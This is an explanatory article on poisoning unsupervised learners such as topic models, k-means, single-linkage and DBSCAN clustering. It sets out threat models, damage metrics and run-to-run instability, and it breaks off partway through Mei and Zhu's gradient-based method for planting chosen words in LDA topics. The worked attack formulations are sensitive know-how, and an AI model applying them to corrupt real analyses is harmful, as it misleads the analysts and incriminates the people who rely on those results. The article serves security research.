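# Data poisoning of topic models, clustering and other unsupervised learners

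## What is an unsupervised learner, and what does it mean to poison one?

Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting the data a machine learning algorithm learns from. Early research dealt mainly with classifiers, which learn from labelled examples how to sort new ones. Attackers can also poison unsupervised learners, which look for groups, themes or directions in unlabelled data.

An analyst with several thousand political speeches and no time to read them might run a topic model, a program that extracts recurring themes from a collection of texts. She would then read the ten most probable words of each theme. If one list began with "tax", "budget" and "spending", she might label it "public finance". An attacker who can add text to the collection could insert a few hundred words chosen to push a new word into that list. The program would still run without error, the list would look much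 like the others, and the analyst would have no correct answers to check it against.

An unsupervised learner is given inputs without the right answers. Its output is a latent structure, meaning topics, clusters, factors or directions that the algorithm infers from regularities in the data. In supervised learning, each training example includes the right answer, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. The algorithm fits a rule from inputs to answers, and anyone can test the rule on labelled examples held back from training. Wu, Nguyen and Luu (2024) report in *A Survey on Neural Topic Models* that researchers still disagree about how to evaluate topic models, because there are no true labels to compare against. Researchers instead use indirect measures, such as how often a topic's top words occur together in a reference corpus.

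### How the main learners work

Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) is the classic topic model. *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Blei, Ng and Jordan, 2003) treats a document as a bag of words, so the input amounts to a document-word matrix with a row for each document, a column for each vocabulary word, and a count in each cell. A topic is a probability distribution over the vocabulary, and a document is a mixture of topics. The model is based on a hypothetical process for generating a document. The process first draws the document's topic proportions, $\theta$, from a Dirichlet distribution, whose draws are sets of proportions that add up to one. Then, for each word, it draws a topic according to $\theta$ and draws the word from that topic. Fitting the model means working backwards from the words to the topics and mixtures that probably produced them.

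Nobody can do this exactly at a reasonable cost. The probability of a document with words $w_1, \dots, w_N$ is

$$p(w \mid \alpha, \beta) = \int p(\theta \mid \alpha) \prod_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{z} p(z \mid \theta)\, p(w_n \mid z, \beta)\, d\theta,$$

where $\alpha$ governs the mixtures, $z$ runs over the topics and $\beta$ is the table of word probabilities in each topic. The sum over topics ties $\theta$ and $\beta$ together in a way that makes the integral intractable. Blei and colleagues therefore use variational inference: they replace the true distribution of the hidden quantities with a simpler one and tune it to lie as close to the true one as possible. Their procedure alternates between two steps. With the topics fixed, it estimates for each word occurrence the share $\phi$ that belongs to each topic. With the shares fixed, it recomputes the topics, making the probability of a word in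 a topic proportional to the number of times the word occurs in the corpus, each occurrence weighted by its share. An occurrence that an attacker has planted enters this count on the same terms as any other.

In the last step, a person interprets the topics and names them. Blei and colleagues fitted 100 topics to 16,000 Associated Press articles and named some of them after reading their top words. The topic they called "Education" starts with "school", "students" and "schools", but its top fifteen words also include "Manigat", "Namphy" and "Haiti", which come from Haitian politics. Clean corpora produce such oddities too, so a word that looks out of place is weak evidence of tampering.

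Clustering algorithms put whole data points into groups. K-means needs the number of groups, $k$, in advance. It places $k$ centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats the last two steps until no point changes group. Because a centre is an average, every member affects its position, and distant members affect it most. Different starting centres can lead to different final clusters, which causes problems for both the analyst and the attacker. Biggio, Ariu and colleagues (2013), in *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, remark that this variability makes it almost impossible to predict reliably how altered data will change the output.

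Single-linkage hierarchical clustering starts with each point as its own cluster and keeps joining the two closest clusters until only one remains. It measures the distance between two clusters by their two nearest members and doesn't use centres. A tree called a dendrogram records which clusters merged and at what distance. To obtain a grouping, the analyst cuts the tree at some height and takes the branches below the cut as clusters, so a lower cut gives more and smaller clusters. The analyst can use a score to choose the height. For a set of malware samples, Biggio and colleagues considered the cuts that gave between 2 and 25 clusters and kept the one with the best Davies-Bouldin index, which measures how compact and well separated the clusters are. They ended up with about nine clusters. Since one pair of close neighbours is enough to join two groups, a single point in the gap between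 them can affect the clustering more than hundreds of points inside them.

DBSCAN, a third clustering algorithm, groups points by density. The analyst sets a radius and a minimum count, MinPts. A point is a core point if at least MinPts points, including itself, lie within the radius. Core points share a cluster if they lie within the radius of one another or are linked by a chain of core points, each within the radius of the next. Other points within the radius of a core point join the cluster at its edge, and the rest count as noise. The number of clusters follows from the data. With MinPts set to 2, DBSCAN gives the same clusters as single linkage cut at the height of the radius, except that it treats isolated points as noise. A chain of closely spaced points therefore merges the clusters at its two ends. Crussell and Kegelmeyer, in *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit*, studied DBSCAN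 as used in AnDarwin, a tool that clusters Android apps tightly enough that two apps in the same cluster are very likely copies.

Factorisation summarises a table of data by a few underlying patterns. Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average from each column, finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. The first few directions often describe the table well. Because variance is calculated from squared distances, a few extreme rows can greatly change the leading direction. Latent semantic indexing, a text method that predates LDA, does something close to PCA with weighted word counts. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates a table $X$ by the product of two smaller tables, $X \approx WH$, that contain no negative numbers. When $X$ holds word counts, as Wu and colleagues explain,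 one factor represents words and the other documents. Without negative numbers, no pattern can cancel another, so the method builds each document by adding parts together, and people read those parts much as they read LDA's topics.

### Poisoning, evasion and the threat model

A poisoning attack adds, changes or removes training data to change the learner's output as the attacker wishes. An evasion attack leaves the training data alone and changes an input to a finished model, as when a spammer rewords a message until an existing filter lets it through. Clustering often produces no finished model to evade. Biggio and colleagues point out that it has no test phase in which the algorithm classifies new data, so an attacker can influence the result only through the points being clustered. A fitted LDA model, however, can estimate the topic mixture of a document that was not in the corpus. A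 writer could word a new document so that the model assigns it to misleading topics, but would have to poison the corpus to change the topics themselves.

Poisoning also differs from ordinary dirty data. Statisticians have studied how stable clusters remain under random disturbance, but Biggio and colleagues warn that those results do not apply to poisoning, because an attacker tailors the disturbance to the algorithm. A method that tolerates many random errors may still fail when an attacker adds a few well-placed points.

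Judging how dangerous an attack is requires specifying the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. Security researchers call this specification a threat model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), still sorts attacks by these properties and by the stage of the system's life at which they occur.

A disruption attack moves the output as far as possible from the clean result, in any direction. A structure-targeted attack pushes the output towards a structure the attacker chose beforehand, as with the doctored speeches. Biggio and colleagues use "poisoning" only for disruption and "obfuscation" for attacks that hide chosen samples inside an existing cluster while leaving the rest of the clustering roughly intact. Both count as poisoning in the broader sense, since both manipulate the data to be clustered.

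Their framework divides the attacker's knowledge into four parts: the data, the features that represent each item, the algorithm (including the rule for cutting a dendrogram) and the algorithm's settings, such as its starting point. Researchers often assume that the attacker knows all four. This worst case is useful for testing a system, but it can overstate what an attacker knows. A more realistic attacker does not have the victim's dataset and collects a substitute from the same source.

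Capability is what the attacker can do to the data. Its main element is the attack budget, which limits how much data the attacker may add or change. There are also limits on how the attacker can create or change each point. An attacker who only wants to spoil a clustering can invent points as long as their values stay within a plausible range, but one who wants to hide malware can't alter it so much that it stops working.

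Biggio and colleagues combine the three parts in one optimisation problem:

$$\max_{A'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \mu}\left[g(A'; \theta)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad A' \in \Omega(A).$$

Here $A$ is the set of samples the attacker starts with, which may be empty, and $A'$ is the set the attacker submits. $\Omega(A)$ contains every set the attacker is able to submit, and $g$ measures how close the outcome comes to the goal. The symbol $\theta$ (unrelated to LDA's topic proportions) is one possible combination of dataset, algorithm and settings, and $\mu$ is the attacker's probability distribution over these combinations. An attacker with perfect knowledge puts all the probability on the true one. Even then the problem is hard, because $g$ depends on what the learner will do with the altered data, and for many algorithms the only way to find out is to run them again.

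### Who supplies the data, and who acts on the result

An attack budget matters in practice because unsupervised learning often runs on data that strangers supplied. Security companies and researchers gather malware with honeypots, machines that expose known weaknesses on purpose so that attackers will infect them. Anyone who writes malware can send samples to a honeypot without access to the rest of the collection. Crussell and Kegelmeyer use the term "found data" for data of uncertain origin and integrity, and give the example of an analyst who looks for spam campaigns by clustering a large email archive, part of which the spammers wrote.

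App markets are similarly open. Crussell, Gibler and Chen (2011) observed in *Attack of the Clones* that most Android markets of the time distributed apps without reviewing them. In *AnDarwin*, they collected 265,359 apps from 17 markets, including Google Play and many third-party stores, to evaluate the tool of that name. Publishing an app in one of those markets could therefore be enough to place a point in the dataset. Likewise, people contribute training data by commenting on a proposed rule if a government agency sorts the comments by theme, or by talking to a chatbot if a company clusters its users' conversations.

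What an attacker gains depends on who uses the output. Malware clusters can be used to automatically write network signatures, the patterns by which security software recognises traffic between infected machines and their controllers. AnDarwin's users look for clusters that contain apps by more than one developer, because at least one of them has probably copied another, so a false merger can put an honest developer under suspicion. Topic models support document retrieval, recommendation and the analysis of trends in opinion. Mei and Zhu (2015) point out in *The Security of Latent Dirichlet Allocation* that if LDA's output affects decisions, especially financial ones, somebody has a reason to tamper with it. The people who make these decisions are poorly placed to notice tampering because, as Crussell and Kegelmeyer note, an analyst working with found data knows little about what the clusters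 would have looked like without the attacker's points.

### Early history

Researchers first worried about corrupted training data in supervised systems and intrusion detection. *Can machine learning be secure?*, from 2006, raised the possibility of an adversary who "mis-trains" a system built to spot attacks on a network. Work on clustering began separately, in the study of surveillance. James Dutrisac's 2007 master's thesis at Queen's University in Ontario, *Counter-Surveillance in an Algorithmic World*, presented ways to subvert three common techniques for analysing surveillance data: classification, cluster analysis and association rules, which record what tends to occur together. He defended such methods partly as a way to protect privacy and civil liberties, so the "attacker" in this literature is not always a criminal.

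*Hiding clusters in adversarial settings* (Dutrisac and Skillicorn, 2008) considers people who want to conceal illicit activity. Their activity makes their records unusual, but only slightly, because they try to look normal. These records form a small "fringe" cluster at the edge of a normal one, which many standard algorithms cannot detect. Dutrisac and Skillicorn also showed that a few carefully chosen extra records could subvert more sophisticated algorithms. Biggio and colleagues credit them with the idea of bridging, in which an attacker places points between two clusters so that the algorithm joins them. In *Adversarial Knowledge Discovery* (2009), Skillicorn argued that analysts in such settings must keep adapting, since both normal behaviour and the adversaries change. In a 2012 chapter, *Knowledge Discovery in Adversarial Settings*, he rejected the usual strategy of fitting a model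 as closely as possible to the available data, because some of the data are untrustworthy and an adversary can too easily predict the resulting model.

In 2013, Biggio and colleagues turned these separate tricks into a general framework, which the threat model above is based on. They tested it on single-linkage clustering, where adding a small share of points did serious damage. Two years later, Mei and Zhu extended structure-targeted poisoning to topic models. They asked how an attacker could make LDA produce the attacker's chosen topics while changing the corpus as little as possible. They used bilevel optimisation, in which one optimisation problem contains another. The attacker optimises the data, knowing that the learner will then fit its model to that data. In their experiments, the method planted chosen words in LDA's topics.

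## What changes for attacker and defender when the data have no labels?

An attacker can often poison a classifier by changing only the labels in its training data. If some of the spam in a training set is labeled "not spam", for example, the filter learns to let similar messages through. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) cites several of these label-flipping methods, which degrade a classifier with very few changes. An unsupervised learner doesn't use labels, so its attacker has to manipulate the data points themselves.

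Without labels, the defender also loses two ways to detect poisoning. A person can spot a mislabelled email when the text advertises cheap pills but the label reads "not spam". An unlabelled document can look odd, but there is no label to check it against. Labels also make possible an automatic check called Reject On Negative Impact, which removes training samples that lower a classifier's accuracy. Someone clustering malware without labels has no accuracy to measure. They could use a score such as the Davies-Bouldin index instead, but it gives better scores to compact, well-separated clusters whether or not they are the right ones.

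### Measuring damage as a distance

Without an error rate, researchers need another way to measure the harm an attack does. Biggio and colleagues compare the algorithm's output with what it would have produced without the attack. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the original data, $f$ the clustering algorithm and $\mathcal{C} = f(\mathcal{D})$ the clean clustering. The attacker adds a set of points $\mathcal{A}'$, and the algorithm clusters $\mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{A}'$. The researcher then removes the attacker's points from the result and compares the grouping of the original points with $\mathcal{C}$. Biggio, Rieck and colleagues (2014) explain in *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* that counting the added points could bias the estimate of the damage.

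To turn the comparison into a number, write each clustering as a matrix $Y$ with a row for each point and a column for each cluster, with a 1 where the point belongs to the cluster and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying $Y$ by its own transpose gives the co-membership matrix $YY^\top$, a table that records, for every pair of points, whether they share a cluster. The distance between two clusterings is

$$d_c(Y, Y') = \lVert YY^\top - Y'Y'^\top \rVert_F,$$

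where the Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Take six points on a line: 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12. They form two natural clusters, {0, 1, 2} and {10, 11, 12}. Suppose an attack makes the algorithm merge them. With $J$ for a three-by-three block of ones, the co-membership matrices before and after are

$$YY^\top = \begin{pmatrix} J & 0 \\ 0 & J \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y'Y'^\top = \begin{pmatrix} J & J \\ J & J \end{pmatrix}.$$

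The two off-diagonal blocks change from zeros to ones. This changes 18 entries, so the distance is $\sqrt{18} \approx 4.24$. Only nine pairs of points have changed their relationship, but the table lists each pair twice, for example as (0, 10) and (10, 0).

If the attack instead broke the data into six clusters of one point each, 12 entries would change and the distance would be about 3.46. By this measure, merging the two clusters does more damage than breaking both up, though an analyst might well disagree. The measure gives every pair equal weight, and joining clusters of sizes $a$ and $b$ changes $2ab$ entries, so an attacker who maximises it will look for large clusters to join. Biggio and colleagues therefore also report two simpler numbers. "Split" is the largest number of final clusters that any one original cluster is spread across, and "merge" is the largest number of original clusters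 with members in any one final cluster. Merging the six points gives a split of 1 and a merge of 2, while breaking them up gives a split of 3 and a merge of 1.

The distance measures change from the clean result, which may itself have been poor. It can also be small when the harm is serious. For example, in a collection of thousands of Android apps, adding an honest developer's app to a cluster of three copies changes only six entries but puts that developer under suspicion.

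For hierarchical clustering, the distance between the clean and poisoned clusterings also depends on where the analyst cuts the dendrogram. Biggio and colleagues assume that after every attack the algorithm picks the cut that brings the result closest to the clean clustering. The measured damage is therefore the minimum across the available cuts. A real analyst could not choose the cut this way, because they would not know the clean clustering.

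Some researchers recover an error rate by adding a labelled task at the end. They poison the unlabelled data used to train an encoder, a network that turns images or text into lists of numbers, and then test a classifier built on those numbers. According to *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026), most poisoning studies of such encoders evaluate attacks this way and therefore offer little insight into how the poison reshapes clusters. The classifier is trained with labels, which someone reading the clusters directly doesn't have.

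### Clusters and topics have no fixed numbers

A clustering program may number the group {0, 1, 2} as cluster 1 on one run and cluster 2 on the next. The grouping is the same, but a point-by-point comparison of cluster numbers would show that all six points had moved. Statisticians call this label switching, although these "labels" are only names the algorithm assigns. Comparing co-membership, meaning which points share a cluster, avoids the problem because swapping the columns of $Y$ leaves $YY^\top$ unchanged.

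Label switching can make an attack look successful when it has achieved nothing. Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra (2022) give the example of four points with the cluster labels 1, 2, 3 and 4, which an attack changes to 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the model is scored as a classifier, its accuracy is now zero, but each point is still in its own cluster. Normalised mutual information (NMI), which measures how much one grouping reveals about another, stays at its maximum of 1.

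Chhabra and colleagues tested how much this matters for deep clustering, in which a neural network learns to group images. They used evasion attacks, which alter the images given to a finished model. One method, SPSA, comes from work on classifiers and tries to make the model give an image any label except the correct one. When SPSA used the true labels against a model called SPICE, on a standard set of small photographs, the NMI was 0.85 before the attack and 0.86 after it. When SPSA used the model's own predictions instead, the NMI fell to 0.64. The researchers' own attack, which pushes each image's cluster probabilities as far as possible from their original values, lowered the NMI to 0.24. The comparison isn't exact, because the two methods limit the changes to an image in different ways. SPSA with the true labels did work against another model, RUC, where it lowered the NMI from 0.81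 to 0.68.

Topic models need an extra step. Steyvers and Griffiths, in *Probabilistic Topic Models*, explain that topics have no inherent order, so topic 5 in one run need not resemble topic 5 in another. To compare two runs, a researcher has to pair up their topics first. Steyvers and Griffiths measured how different two topics $\phi'$ and $\phi''$ are with a symmetric form of the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

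$$KL = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k} \phi'_k \log_2 \frac{\phi'_k}{\phi''_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k} \phi''_k \log_2 \frac{\phi''_k}{\phi'_k},$$

where $k$ runs over the vocabulary. The result is zero for identical topics and grows as their word probabilities diverge. They then reordered the topics of one run so that each lined up with a similar topic in the other. An attacker who wants LDA to produce a particular topic has to solve the same matching problem, since the topic may turn up under any number.

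Pairing topics across runs can also hide a planted topic. If both runs have 100 topics, one-to-one matching pairs every topic, including the planted one, and an average over all 100 pairs may barely change. The worst-matched pairs are more informative, but topics also match badly for reasons unrelated to poisoning.

### Telling an attack from ordinary instability

Steyvers and Griffiths fitted LDA twice to the same 37,651 educational texts, changing only the random starting point. Most of the 100 topics had a close counterpart in the other run. In the worst-matched pair, both topics were about money, but one topic's word list included "gold", "poor", "rich" and "silver" while the other's included "bank", "income", "interest" and "tax". If a stranger had added texts between the two runs, an analyst could easily have blamed the stranger for the difference.

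Later studies found much variation of this kind. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026), an analysis of Reddit discussions about generative AI in education, reran LDA with five additional random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. The word lists of matched topics had an average overlap of about 0.34 (shared words divided by all distinct words in the two lists), which means that lists of equal length shared about half their words. Yet the coherence score ranked the models with 15, 18 and 20 topics in the same order for every seed. A quality score for the whole model can therefore stay steady while individual topics change.

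Standard topic-clustering programs also produce different clusters from run to run. *TriTopic* (2026) reports an adjusted Rand index of only about 0.72 between runs, on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means agreement no better than chance. That figure supports the paper's case for its own competing method, so an independent measurement would be useful.

The six points show how this affects the measurement of damage. With three clusters instead of two, k-means ends with {0, 1}, {2} and {10, 11, 12} if its centres start at 1, 2 and 11, and with {0, 1, 2}, {10} and {11, 12} if they start at 1, 10 and 11. Both results fit the data equally well, and the distance between them is $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$. An experimenter who ran k-means once before an attack and once after, and found a distance of 2.83, would have no evidence that the attack had done anything.

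A fair experiment needs a baseline. The researcher runs the learner many times on clean data, measures the distances between those runs, and checks whether the poisoned results lie further away. *The Differential Meaning of Models* (2025) makes a related comparison for LDA without an attacker. It looks at how each model arranges the documents relative to one another, because two models with different-looking topics can organise the documents in the same way. It also compares the differences between seeds against models with random relationships between documents and against a model in which all documents are equally related. Among the settings tried, the choice of seed mattered most with 5 topics and least with 200, so experiments that attack models with few topics need an especially careful baseline.

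Single linkage has no random start, so the same data and settings give the same dendrogram, apart from ties. That makes it easier to study than LDA or k-means, and any change in its output after an attack must come from the data or the choice of cut.

A defender usually has only the data that arrived, including the poison. Rerunning the learner with new seeds shows which topics depend on the starting point, but every run uses the same poisoned corpus, so a well-planted topic may appear in all of them. Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Repeatability is not recovery*, found that even without an attacker, agreement between runs is weak evidence that the topics are correct. They generated 50 artificial corpora from known topics and fitted LDA to each one 50 times. The topics from repeated fits generally resembled one another more than they resembled the known topics.

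### The data being clustered are the only way in

Since plain clustering has no test phase, an attacker can poison it but not evade it. Biggio and colleagues add in a footnote that someone might still probe a clustering algorithm only to learn how it works.

Without labels, a malware sample is both an item the analyst wants to classify and part of the evidence that determines the classes. When its author changes it to look like another family, the change affects which class it is assigned to and may also move the class boundaries for everyone else's samples.

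Evasion is possible against a fitted topic model. *EvaLDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) changes documents after LDA has learned its topics. In a collection of machine learning papers, replacing 1% of a document's words with similar ones moved a chosen topic from tenth place to around seventh, on average, in that document's topic ranking. The topic mixtures of all the other papers stay the same. Zhou and colleagues mention peer reviewer assignment as one use of LDA where this matters, since an author could alter a paper to steer it towards different referees.

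### How the 2013 framework redefines an attacker's goals

Biggio and colleagues adapted their framework from earlier work on classifiers and had to redefine some of its terms. They call an attack targeted if it affects the clustering of only particular samples, and indiscriminate if it can affect any sample. They also distinguish violations of integrity, availability and privacy, as computer security does.

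In an integrity violation against a classifier, the attacker gets malicious samples past the detector without changing how it treats legitimate ones. Clustering generally has no "malicious" class, so Biggio and colleagues redefine the violation as moving chosen samples into a different group with little change to the rest. An availability violation makes a system useless, either by causing as many classifier errors as possible or by changing the clustering result as much as possible. In a privacy violation, the attacker works backwards from the clusters to learn about the people in the data. Biggio and colleagues include this third goal in their framework but develop attacks only for the other two.

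The framework's general optimisation problem averages the attacker's success over everything they are unsure about, which for k-means or LDA can include the random start. Points that work from one start may fail from another, so an attacker who doesn't know the seed should choose points that do well across many starts.

If the attacker knows everything, the average disappears. An availability attack with a budget of $m$ added points becomes

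$$\max_{\mathcal{A}'} \; d_c\big(\mathcal{C},\, f_{\mathcal{D}}(\mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{A}')\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\mathcal{A}'| \le m, \quad x_{\text{lb}} \le a' \le x_{\text{ub}},$$

where $f_{\mathcal{D}}$ means that the comparison covers the original points only. The lower and upper bounds, $x_{\text{lb}}$ and $x_{\text{ub}}$, keep each added point $a'$ within a fixed range, such as the range of the existing data.

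Later researchers changed these assumptions. The attacker in *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering* (2020) knows neither the algorithm nor its settings, and alters samples already in the dataset instead of adding new ones. The attacker in *Sonic* (2024) also alters some existing samples, but knows how the algorithm works and uses that knowledge to attack larger datasets faster. Because neither attack adds points that can be dropped before measuring the damage, researchers must decide whether to count the altered samples.

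### Disruption and structure-targeted attacks

The availability attack above is a disruption attack. A structure-targeted attack replaces the clean clustering in the formula with a target $\mathcal{C}^t$, and the attacker tries to get close to it:

$$\min_{\mathcal{A}'} \; d_c\big(\mathcal{C}^t,\, f(\mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{A}')\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_i \lVert a_i - a'_i \rVert_2 \le d_{\max}.$$

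Here the attacker starts with samples $a_i$, such as pieces of malware, and may move each one by at most $d_{\max}$. The comparison now includes these samples because the attacker's goal concerns where they end up in the result. "Structure-targeted" means the attacker specifies an output, whereas "targeted" in the 2013 framework means the attack affects only certain samples. Mei and Zhu's attack on LDA is structure-targeted even though changing a topic can alter the topic mixtures of many documents.

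An attacker can't choose just any target, because the learner still picks the output that best satisfies its own criterion. For example, no amount of added data will make k-means with two clusters group the six points as {0, 2, 11} and {1, 10, 12}. K-means assigns each point to its nearest centre, so on a line the boundary lies halfway between the two centres and all points on the same side share a cluster. If 0 and 11 share a cluster, then 1, 2 and 10 must be in it too.

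An attacker can merge all six points into one cluster by adding a single point at 100. With centres starting at 0 and 10, k-means first forms {0, 1, 2} and {10, 11, 12, 100}. The centres move to 1 and 33.25, which puts the boundary just above 17. On the next pass, all six original points fall into one cluster and 100 is alone in the other. The distance from the clean result is the 4.24 worked out earlier. If the attacker can only add values between 0 and 12, no number of added points can cause this merger, because 0 and 12 end up in different clusters as long as both clusters contain a point. Single linkage lacks this protection, since points placed in the gap can join the two groups.

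LDA divides each occurrence of a word among the topics in shares that add up to one. An attacker can therefore move "tax" from one topic to another, but can't remove it from all of them while it remains in the documents. No budget is enough to reach a target that violates this constraint, so failing to reach it doesn't measure how well LDA resists poisoning.

An attacker can choose a reachable target by starting from the clean result and changing as little as possible. Biggio and colleagues did this with images of handwritten digits. The clean data contained 330 images each of 0, 1 and 6, and the attacker held 100 images of 3. The attacker aimed to keep the three existing clusters and add the 3s to the 6s. The attack moved each 3 in a straight line towards the nearest 6, as far as the limit $d_{\max}$ allowed. When $d_{\max}$ was between about 3 and 4, single linkage produced almost exactly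 the target, and the altered images still looked much like 3s. Above 4, some of the 3s separated from the 6s again, because a few altered images had acted as bridges between the two groups and moving them further broke the connection. The method always used the full allowance, so an attacker who checked the clustering along the way could have avoided this by stopping sooner.

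## How can an attacker choose what a topic model will find?

In the experiment with handwritten digits, the attacker knew to move each image towards the nearest 6. The effect of adding a word to a document is much harder to predict. LDA may attribute the new word to any topic, in proportions that depend on the rest of the document and on every other document in the corpus. An attacker who wants a certain word in a certain topic therefore has to work out which documents to change, perhaps out of thousands, and by how much. Mei and Zhu formulated this as an optimisation problem and found a practical way to solve it approximately.

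### The attacker's goal and limits

The attacker first fits LDA to the clean corpus and then edits the resulting topics. For example, to plant "tariff" in the public finance topic of the political speeches, the attacker could raise its probability in that topic to the level of the ten most probable words, lower the other words' probabilities slightly so that the total is still one, and leave the other topics unchanged. The result is a set of target topics, $\beta^*$. Because they differ little from the topics LDA found in the clean data, LDA can probably be made to produce them, and an analyst who reads them will find little out of place besides "tariff".

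The attacker then needs a risk function, a number that measures how far the fitted topics $\hat\beta$ are from the target. The simplest choice is squared distance,

$$R = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k}\sum_{v}\left(\hat\beta_{kv} - \beta^*_{kv}\right)^2,$$

where $k$ runs over the topics and $v$ over the vocabulary. The trouble with it is that a vocabulary has thousands of words and the analyst reads only ten or so per topic. Suppose "tariff" is 0.008 short of its target and 5,000 other words are each off by 0.0001. "Tariff" adds 0.000064 to the sum of squares and the other words together add 0.00005, so the attacker would spend much of the budget on words that nobody will look at. Mei and Zhu therefore also use a version that ignores differences smaller than a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

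$$R_\varepsilon = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k}\sum_{v}\max\left(0,\; |\hat\beta_{kv} - \beta^*_{kv}| - \varepsilon\right)^2.$$

With a tolerance of 0.0002, the 5,000 words add nothing to the risk. But the attacker can't set the tolerance too high. At 0.001, the risk function would count "tariff" as correct once its probability reached 0.007, and if the tenth word has a probability of 0.008, an analyst reading the top ten words would not see "tariff".

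Finally, the attacker sets limits on the changes, one for the whole corpus and one for each document. Let $M$ be the document-word matrix that the attacker submits, with $m_{dv}$ the count of word $v$ in document $d$, and let $M^0$ be the clean one. If the budget counts words added or removed, the attacker may choose any non-negative $M$ that satisfies

$$\sum_{d,v}|m_{dv} - m^0_{dv}| \le L \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{v}|m_{dv} - m^0_{dv}| \le L_d \;\text{ for every document } d.$$

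The limit per document matters because a budget on total change tends to produce attacks that concentrate the changes in one place. *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) shows this with a simpler attack on supervised learning, in which the attacker wants to hide a warming trend. The data are the number of days that Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen in each year from 1900 to 2000, and a straight line fitted to them falls by about 0.1 days a year. If the attacker minimizes the sum of squared changes, the best attack alters almost every year a little, and by the paper's formula no year changes by more than about five days. If the attacker minimizes the sum of absolute changes, the best attack alters a single year at one end of the record by about 170 days. This changes fewer days in total, but anyone who plotted the data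 would notice it. A word budget for LDA also adds up absolute changes, so without a limit per document the attacker might end up adding "tariff" many times to a handful of speeches.

With the goal and limits in place, the attacker's problem is

$$\min_{M}\; R\big(\hat\beta(M)\big) \quad\text{subject to the limits, where } \hat\beta(M) \text{ are the topics LDA fits to } M.$$

Choosing the corpus is a bilevel optimisation problem because fitting LDA is itself an optimisation problem. The attacker searches over corpora, and for each one the victim's program searches over topic models.

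### Turning two problems into one

Finding the best single change to a corpus by altering each count in turn, refitting LDA and checking whether the risk went down would take one refit per count. That is five million refits for a corpus with 1,000 documents and a vocabulary of 5,000 words. To avoid this, the attacker needs the gradient, which is the rate at which the risk changes with each count, for all counts at once. Calculating a gradient usually means differentiating a formula, but no formula gives LDA's topics as a function of the corpus, because LDA finds them with a procedure that runs until it converges.

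Mei and Zhu get round this by using what must be true when the procedure has settled. Blei and Lafferty, in *Topic Models*, explain the version of variational inference that matters here. It keeps three sets of numbers: $\lambda_{kv}$, the credited count of word $v$ in topic $k$; $\gamma_{dk}$, the weight of topic $k$ in document $d$; and $\phi_{dvk}$, the share of word $v$ in document $d$ that belongs to topic $k$. When it stops, they satisfy

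$$\lambda_{kv} = \eta + \sum_{d} m_{dv}\,\phi_{dvk}, \qquad \gamma_{dk} = \alpha_k + \sum_{v} m_{dv}\,\phi_{dvk},$$

$$\phi_{dvk} \propto \exp\Big(\Psi(\gamma_{dk}) + \Psi(\lambda_{kv}) - \Psi(\Lambda_k)\Big), \qquad \Lambda_k = \sum_{v}\lambda_{kv}.$$

Here $\eta$ is a small count that every word starts with in every topic, and $\alpha_k$ is a small count that topic $k$ starts with in every document. The digamma function $\Psi$ behaves much like a logarithm, so $\exp(\Psi(x))$ is close to $x - \tfrac{1}{2}$ unless $x$ is small. The share of a word that goes to a topic is therefore roughly proportional to the topic's weight in the document times the word's probability in the topic, $\hat\beta_{kv} = \lambda_{kv}/\Lambda_k$. As Blei and Lafferty note, every occurrence of a word in the same document gets the same shares. The attacker can therefore plan the whole attack in terms of counts, without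 deciding where in a speech to put the extra words.

These equations are the optimality conditions of the inner problem. Where they hold, no small adjustment to the three sets of numbers improves the fit, at least to a first approximation. The attacker replaces "the topics LDA fits to $M$" with "numbers that satisfy these equations", which leaves a single optimisation problem with the equations as constraints. For the supervised learners in their other paper, Mei and Zhu require the learner's objective to be convex (roughly bowl-shaped), so that any numbers satisfying the conditions give the true minimum. LDA's objective isn't convex, so many different topic models can satisfy the equations for the same corpus, and the attacker works with whichever one the fitting procedure reached.

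### The gradient and a cheaper substitute

An equation can give the rate at which its unknown changes with a parameter, even when nobody has solved it for the unknown. Take $x^2 - m = 0$, with $x = 3$ when $m = 9$. The left side changes by $2x$ per unit of $x$ and by $-1$ per unit of $m$, so to keep it at zero, $x$ must change by $1/(2x) = 1/6$ per unit of $m$. At that rate, $x$ is about 3.017 when $m$ is 9.1, which is correct to three decimal places.

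The implicit function theorem extends this reasoning to many unknowns. Collect all of LDA's numbers in one long list $x$, and write the optimality conditions as $f(M, x) = 0$. Then

$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial M} = -\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial M},$$

provided that $f$ is smooth and the inverse exists. The matrix $\partial f/\partial x$ has a row and a column for every unknown. Blei and Lafferty fitted 50 topics to 21,434 articles from the journal *Science*, with a vocabulary of 10,000 terms. That gives 500,000 values of $\lambda$ and over a million values of $\gamma$, so even without the shares $\phi$ the matrix would have about 2.5 trillion entries and fill some 20 terabytes. Iterative solvers can avoid storing the inverse, but the attacker would still have to solve an enormous system of equations at every step.

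Mei and Zhu's way out is to pretend that the shares stay where they are. Add one occurrence of word $v$ to document $d$. In the equation for $\lambda_{kv}$, the count $m_{dv}$ goes up by one, so the topic's count for the word rises by the share that multiplies it:

$$\frac{\partial \lambda_{kv}}{\partial m_{dv}} \approx \phi_{dvk}.$$

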